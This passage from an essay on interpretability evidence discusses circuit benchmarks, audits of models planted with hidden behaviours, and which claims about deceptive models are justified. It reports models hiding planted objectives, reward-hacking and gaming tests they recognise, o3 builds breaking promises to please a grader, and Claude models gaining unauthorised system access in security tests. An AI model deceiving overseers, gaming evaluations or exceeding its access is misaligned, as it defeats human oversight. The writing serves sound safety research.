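A method can match a network's behaviour much more closely than another without being much better at finding its circuit. Edge-level subnetwork probing and single-gradient attribution patching recovered the true edges about equally well (average precision of 0.51 and 0.49), but the circuits from subnetwork probing matched the network's behaviour much more closely, with an average distance of 0.05 compared with 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match.

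One likely source of missed edges is that many methods score each edge separately. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching the first − effect of patching the second.

When either of two routes is enough to produce the right answer, the interaction is as large as the joint effect, and a method that tests edges one at a time will miss both routes.

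### MIB and its leaderboards

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test circuit searches on four ordinary language models and one small network trained to follow a known circuit for indirect object identification. For the ordinary models, they measure the share of behaviour recovered at ten circuit sizes, then score both the area under the resulting curve and the distance between the curve and 100%. A method whose circuits recover 150% of the behaviour at every size gets 1.5 on the first score, higher than the 1 a perfect match would get, and 0.5 on the second, where 0 is best.

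Exact patching of every edge gave the best match to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But in the network with the known circuit, its AUROC was 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. The best method, a form of attribution patching, got 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge independently. One small network isn't enough to show which methods are best, but the result is a reason not to choose a method by how well its circuits reproduce a model's outputs.

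Later work on the same benchmark has improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several searches and filtering out components with unstable contributions both helped. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a search called JuntaLearner and compares it with another, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr did better on the area under the curve, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's behaviour. When overshooting counted as an error, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of 12 and MAttr scored 1.0.

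MIB also tests methods for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2, on easy science questions, swapping this variable had the predicted effect 76% of the time with distributed alignment search, 63% with selected neurons and 54% with sparse autoencoder features, averaged over layers. Here too the algorithm is only a hypothesis about the model, so the scores measure agreement with that hypothesis.

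In the 2025 competition, methods that used non-linear maps made large gains on this part of the benchmark. Some of this may be real progress, but given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a higher score could also mean that the map itself has learned the task. Running the same methods on untrained networks would help distinguish the two.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a large language model and ask auditors to discover it. In a 2025 audit described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found a hidden objective that involved exploiting flaws in the reward signal. Teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor and gives it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate.

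Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing it, then trained the model not to disclose it. The agent questioned the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

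With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse, and their value depended on how the target had been trained. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. When that training was stronger, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate.

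In one case, features from a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in eight runs out of 16, up from one. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems. These pointed to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent didn't work out what they meant, so a method can fail an audit even when it returns correct evidence.

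Researchers also know less about the mechanism in an audit than in a compiled network. They know which behaviour they planted, but not which components produce it, so success doesn't confirm a circuit. The success rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty and every model has a planted behaviour. False alarms did occur. For example, a tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have. Adding models with nothing planted would help, although the original Llama may have undesirable habits of its own, and an auditor who correctly identified one would get no credit.

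Several later papers suggest that these results depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method strongly affects how easy such models are to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that make clinical decisions. Auditors without access to a model's internals succeeded more often when the model mentioned its bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). So an audit may be measuring how openly a model talks about its bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

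### Running a method where there is nothing to find

A negative control tests a method on a network that lacks the learned mechanism. In two earlier examples, Makelov and colleagues found a working direction in a random MLP block, and Sutter and colleagues matched untrained Pythia models perfectly to an algorithm for indirect object identification.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on both the original and the random models, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it. A language model then used the description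 to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the feature.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, so the scoring could detect a complete lack of structure. But in the largest model, a high score was about as likely for a random network as for a trained one, so it was almost no evidence that training had produced the feature.

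The features from random networks are not necessarily spurious. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature that responds to the word "dog" may describe its activations correctly. To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the activity on each token. A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it didn't. The measure is crude, since a feature could respond to many unrelated tokens, but it detected a difference that the usual scores missed.

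Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. The comparison is most useful when the random network keeps as much of the original as possible, because the difference in scores then reflects what the network learned. In their tests, random networks gave results closest to those of trained models when they kept the size of the trained weights, and less close when they used the models' actual starting weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its starting weights might therefore attribute too much to training.

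### Are built networks too tidy?

Built networks may be easier to interpret than naturally trained ones. Each InterpBench network does one small task, while a language model uses the same weights for many. The benchmark also includes only circuits that training can reproduce. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 networks, 21 failed a check of whether they behaved like the original program. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas undesirable behaviour that develops naturally may be more spread out.

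Gupta and colleagues reply that their InterpBench networks resemble ordinary ones in important respects. The weights they examined were distributed similarly. They also ran ACDC on compiled, InterpBench and ordinary networks for the same tasks, and removed the components it rejected. The accuracy of the InterpBench networks then tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did. This is good evidence that InterpBench improves on compiled networks. But the ordinary networks were also small and did one task each, so the comparison doesn't show that InterpBench networks resemble a large language model.

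Their other reply is that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on advanced language models. Jonas and Kording make a similar argument about chips and brains. The argument is good when the simple network has the properties the method needs. It doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders, which Gupta and colleagues left out because their networks had too few features for a meaningful test. It also doesn't apply when a method fails because of how researchers built the network, and the small gradients may have caused a failure of this kind.

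Researchers can make the test cases less artificial by letting networks learn their own solutions. One approach is weight-sparse training, which Barez and colleagues include among the methods for making networks interpretable by design. It keeps most weights at zero, so each component has few connections and circuits are easier to trace. But since nobody prescribes the circuit, researchers have to establish it by intervention before using it to grade other methods. The sparsity may also lead the network to learn a different algorithm than it otherwise would.

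Networks trained on modular addition or rearrangements don't have this restriction, and researchers have worked out some of their mechanisms in great detail. These networks would make good additional tests, although they too are small and each does only one task.

Passing these tests justifies trusting a method on mechanisms like the ones tested. ACDC's results on InterpBench give reason to expect it to find many of the important connections in a small network that does one task, with each step in its own head or MLP block. They don't provide an error rate for a language model with redundant routes or several variables in one component. A researcher can get closer to such an error rate by building a test around the specific claim she wants to make, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with their small two-rule transformers.

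## What evidence a safety claim needs

Suppose a company has studied a language model and wants to tell the public whether the model deceives users. The company could make any of five claims, which depend on quite different assumptions about the model's mechanism. The table gives the main rival explanation for each claim and an experiment that would distinguish the two.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Discriminating test | Can it rest on a how-possibly explanation? |
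|---|---|---|---|
| An internal signal predicts deception | The signal tracks something that accompanied deception in the examples | Collect cases that have one without the other | Yes, or on no explanation at all |
| The model contains a mechanism for deception | The intervention disrupted the model or created the effect itself | Compare with equally strong interventions elsewhere in the model | Only as a reason for caution |
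| The developer has removed the mechanism | Another route can produce the same behaviour | Search the edited model afresh and try to bring the behaviour back | No |
| The model contains no such mechanism | The search missed it | Plant a similar mechanism and see whether the search finds it | No |
| What makes the model honest in tests will keep it honest elsewhere | Something else makes it honest in tests | Create a situation in which the two causes lead to different actions | No |

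### A signal that warns of deception

A probe can warn of deception without explaining how the model carries it out, just as a barometer can help predict the weather without affecting it. To claim that a probe does this, a developer needs to know how often it catches deception and how often it raises a false alarm, on cases that nobody used to build it. Barez and colleagues mention "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide harmful behaviour from standard evaluations. In 2024, other researchers detected this behaviour from the models' activations.

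However, a detector can do well for the wrong reason. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of research strategy from December 2025, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. To check for this, a researcher could test it on lies without admissions and on admissions without lies, such as lines from a play.

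A monitor that passes these tests may still stop working, without an error message, when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking monitors continuously on live data. They also warn that attackers who know which features a monitor reads can write inputs that avoid activating them. Knowing the mechanism helps against such attacks, because a signal that the model needs in order to deceive is harder to avoid than one that merely accompanies deception.

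### Finding a harmful mechanism and removing it

A how-possibly explanation may be a good enough reason to delay a release, since an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. To claim that the model actually uses the mechanism, researchers need to intervene in the original model while it processes ordinary inputs, with controls like those Quirke used for attention heads.

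It takes more evidence to show that a mechanism is gone. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report which concludes that the developer has completely removed a circuit for deception, although a backup pathway emerged after the removal. Such a pathway could emerge immediately through self-repair, as with the backup name movers in GPT-2, or during later training. Rechecking the original circuit wouldn't reveal the problem, because that circuit is inactive.

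The researcher has to study the edited model as if it were a new one and try to bring the behaviour back. Barez and colleagues note that certain prompts may still retrieve some of the knowledge that erasure methods are meant to remove. Retraining is another possible test. If the edit has only blocked the usual route, the model should relearn the behaviour faster than a similar model that never had it.

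Removal is harder to verify in some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Editing an early layer can change which experts the router selects later, so the edited model may use components that were inactive during the original analysis.

A developer can avoid much of this work by claiming only that the edited model no longer deceived anyone in a stated set of tests. That claim is about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on which mechanism remains.

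### Showing that something is absent

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once with more than 95% probability. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The tests have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of the same question don't count as 300 tests. The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested.

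A search inside the model needs even more care. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that fine-tunes a model and then examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model is safer. But it didn't examine features with harmless-looking descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to this search because the team didn't choose the features at random. Even if it had, and every test was reliable, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of the features contribute to deception. In a transcoder with 10 million features, like the one Ameisen and colleagues used, that could still be almost 30,000.

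Searches for circuits have the same problem. In another of the survey's examples, researchers report finding no deception circuit, but their analysis covered only 30% of the model's computations, so a circuit could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they searched, for example by reporting that they found no such circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. If they searched a substitute model, they can only say that they found no such circuit in the substitute.

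Even a search of the whole model can miss things. If the search has a chance d of finding a mechanism that is present, and never reports one that is absent, then by Bayes's rule

odds of presence after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − d).

In AuditBench, the best tool led the agent to the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. Someone who began with even odds that a model had a hidden behaviour, and found nothing with a tool this good, should still put the probability at about 30%. This assumes that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. Planting a similar mechanism in a copy of the model is a way to estimate how often a search would find it. Without such an estimate, it's hard to interpret a search that finds nothing.

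A proof could make an exhaustive search unnecessary. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation, a framework from physics that replaces fine detail with a coarser description while tracking which details still matter. The proposal aims to bound how much the omitted details can affect the model's behaviour. If that bound were low enough, nobody would have to examine the details one by one. Compact proofs already do something similar for small networks that compose permutations, but for language models this is still a research agenda.

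### Whether good behaviour will continue

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Running more of the original tests would only have given a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

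A claim that good behaviour will continue has to address what causes it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested two possible causes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may become a reward-seeker, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

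To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

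| What the documents said | Model that follows its developers | Reward-seeker | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completion, the leadership prefers honesty | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 87% of the time |
| The grader rewards honesty, the leadership prefers completion | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise | Broke it 24% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

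Both versions came from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. In the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion. In the early version, they were about twice as high. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept the promise in both conditions.

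The researchers used documents instead of describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model said it would side with users because graders would reward that. Its choice alone would have looked like evidence against reward-seeking.

A preliminary experiment also showed why the documents have to set two parties against each other. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership received documents saying that EU law preferred a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow EU law. A model that follows its developers might likewise adopt the grader's preferences because it assumes that the developers share them. Stating that the developers and the grader disagree removes this ambiguity.

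As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test consistently identified the party each version had learned to please. If the documents about the grader had just been more persuasive, the test should have identified the grader every time. In a separate comparison, training a model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

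Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 also leaned further towards the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. But Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

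The experiment gives good evidence that beliefs about the grader helped cause the late version's behaviour, although it doesn't identify the components involved. That may be enough for some safety claims. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. This difference affects how the model would act once nobody is supervising it.

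### Circuits filed with a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale investigated what would happen if a provider filed a circuit in this documentation and another analyst repeated the search for the circuit with different but defensible settings.

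Under Mahale's fixed rule for turning the circuits into statements for such a filing, two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers and described it as widely distributed. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in a few components in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential setting, but even when every analyst used the same one, the statements differed 59.4% of the time.

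Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to agree. Mahale tried six versions of the statement, and none passed. Even the simplest, with two possible answers, reached only 73% agreement.

Some of this disagreement came from tiny circuits that did little better than guessing, so a regulator could start by requiring circuits that do the task. But agreement between analysts can also be meaningless. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and random circuits of those sizes also agreed completely with one another. A provider could therefore pass Mahale's test by considering only very large circuits, without showing that the search had found anything. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages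 may be quite different for the systems the law is meant to cover.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with one source of disagreement, the choice of examples. Their program deletes examples at random, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if it is confident that the search would select that component in more than a share τ of such runs. It then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the component will stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

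r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(chance of deleting each example), rounded down.

For images, the usual settings are τ = 0.95 and a 60% chance of deletion. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. A 99% chance of deletion would extend the guarantee to changes in 59 examples, but the search would have to work with about 1% of the examples.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. When either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. If it always tests them in the same order, the certificate would guarantee a circuit that leaves out a route the network can use.

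The circuits' accuracy doesn't show that they describe how the model actually works either. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model 7%. If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, it isn't describing how the model handles that photograph. The researchers also scored each circuit only on pictures of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

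### How laboratories word their evidence

Developers publish internal evidence in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, and in accounts of incidents. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. To know how many episodes really involved awareness of a grader, a reader would need the monitor's false-alarm rate, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of episodes would give the same figure even if none of them did.

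The evidence from Claude Fable 5 supports a stronger claim. Probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. When researchers pushed its activations away from the direction associated with graders, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is evidence that the model uses the representation. But a strong push in almost any direction could make a model worse at its tasks, so the important comparison is with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

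Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use stronger wording. They report cases in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Given Šekrst and Geld's objection, it would be safer to say that the activations contained information associated with tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment had given the models access to the internet. The company says it believes that motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task partly caused the incidents. It says it is still analysing them and plans an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

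This caution is appropriate, because "motivated reasoning" is a filler term in Craver's sense, one that describes a tendency without specifying the process behind it. A rival explanation is that the models honestly mistook outside computers for part of the exercise. To test this, researchers could rerun the scenarios in a sealed copy of the environment with much clearer signs that the systems are real. Honest mistakes should then become rare, while motivated reasoning might continue. The result would affect what to fix, since clearer instructions might prevent honest mistakes but do little about motivated reasoning.

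These statements are about signals, causal effects and probable causes, which is roughly what current methods can support. None of them is a claim that a model lacks a harmful mechanism.

### How much mechanistic evidence to require

The argument for requiring mechanistic evidence has become stronger as models' outputs have become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who reads only the outputs of such models may miss more of how the models produced them.

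Yet the teams that might supply a full mechanistic explanation have mostly stopped aiming for one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now works on tasks with measurable results, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers planted in a model. The team says it gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering because sparse autoencoders still make significant errors, self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and models increasingly work through long series of steps with outside tools. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

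Anthropic's team made a similar change over the past year. Lindsey says it used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of unwanted behaviour.

Google DeepMind argues that partial understanding can be enough, using Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests, and they used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive the direction they subtracted. They still found misaligned behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

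This is a good argument for using such methods to find problems, but it doesn't show that they can establish safety. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour could have been above 8%. Subtracting the direction might also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty and says researchers have to verify that the behaviour depends on the model's awareness of being evaluated. So even the pragmatic method relies on a small how-actually claim, that the direction represents this awareness.

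Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out the research that stronger claims need. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that use only outputs, but are judged by the same measures of success. Only work that scores well then survives, whether or not it has improved understanding. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that people can rarely predict how an important scientific discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to justify their work by what it would achieve within ten years. Another reader replies that most progress comes from small improvements.

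The critics are right about claims of removal, absence and continued good behaviour. Rival explanations for these claims predict the same results on ordinary tests, so scoring well on those tests doesn't rule them out. But Google DeepMind's idea of a useful task is broader than the critics suggest, because it includes testing predictions made from a hypothesis. Some of these predictions can distinguish rival mechanisms. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

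Requiring a complete explanation of every model would be a poor rule, because developers couldn't meet it and might respond by submitting circuits like those in Mahale's study. Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be free to release models that meet rigorous practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. They also think mechanistic evidence should be one of several safeguards.

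A more reasonable standard would require how-actually evidence only for the part of the mechanism that a claim depends on. A developer who says a model is honest because it follows her intentions should have to show what it does when it believes the grader wants something else, but she wouldn't have to trace every attention head involved. If she can't provide this evidence, she can still report how the model behaved in tests, but she should justify the release by pointing to monitoring and limits on what the model can do.
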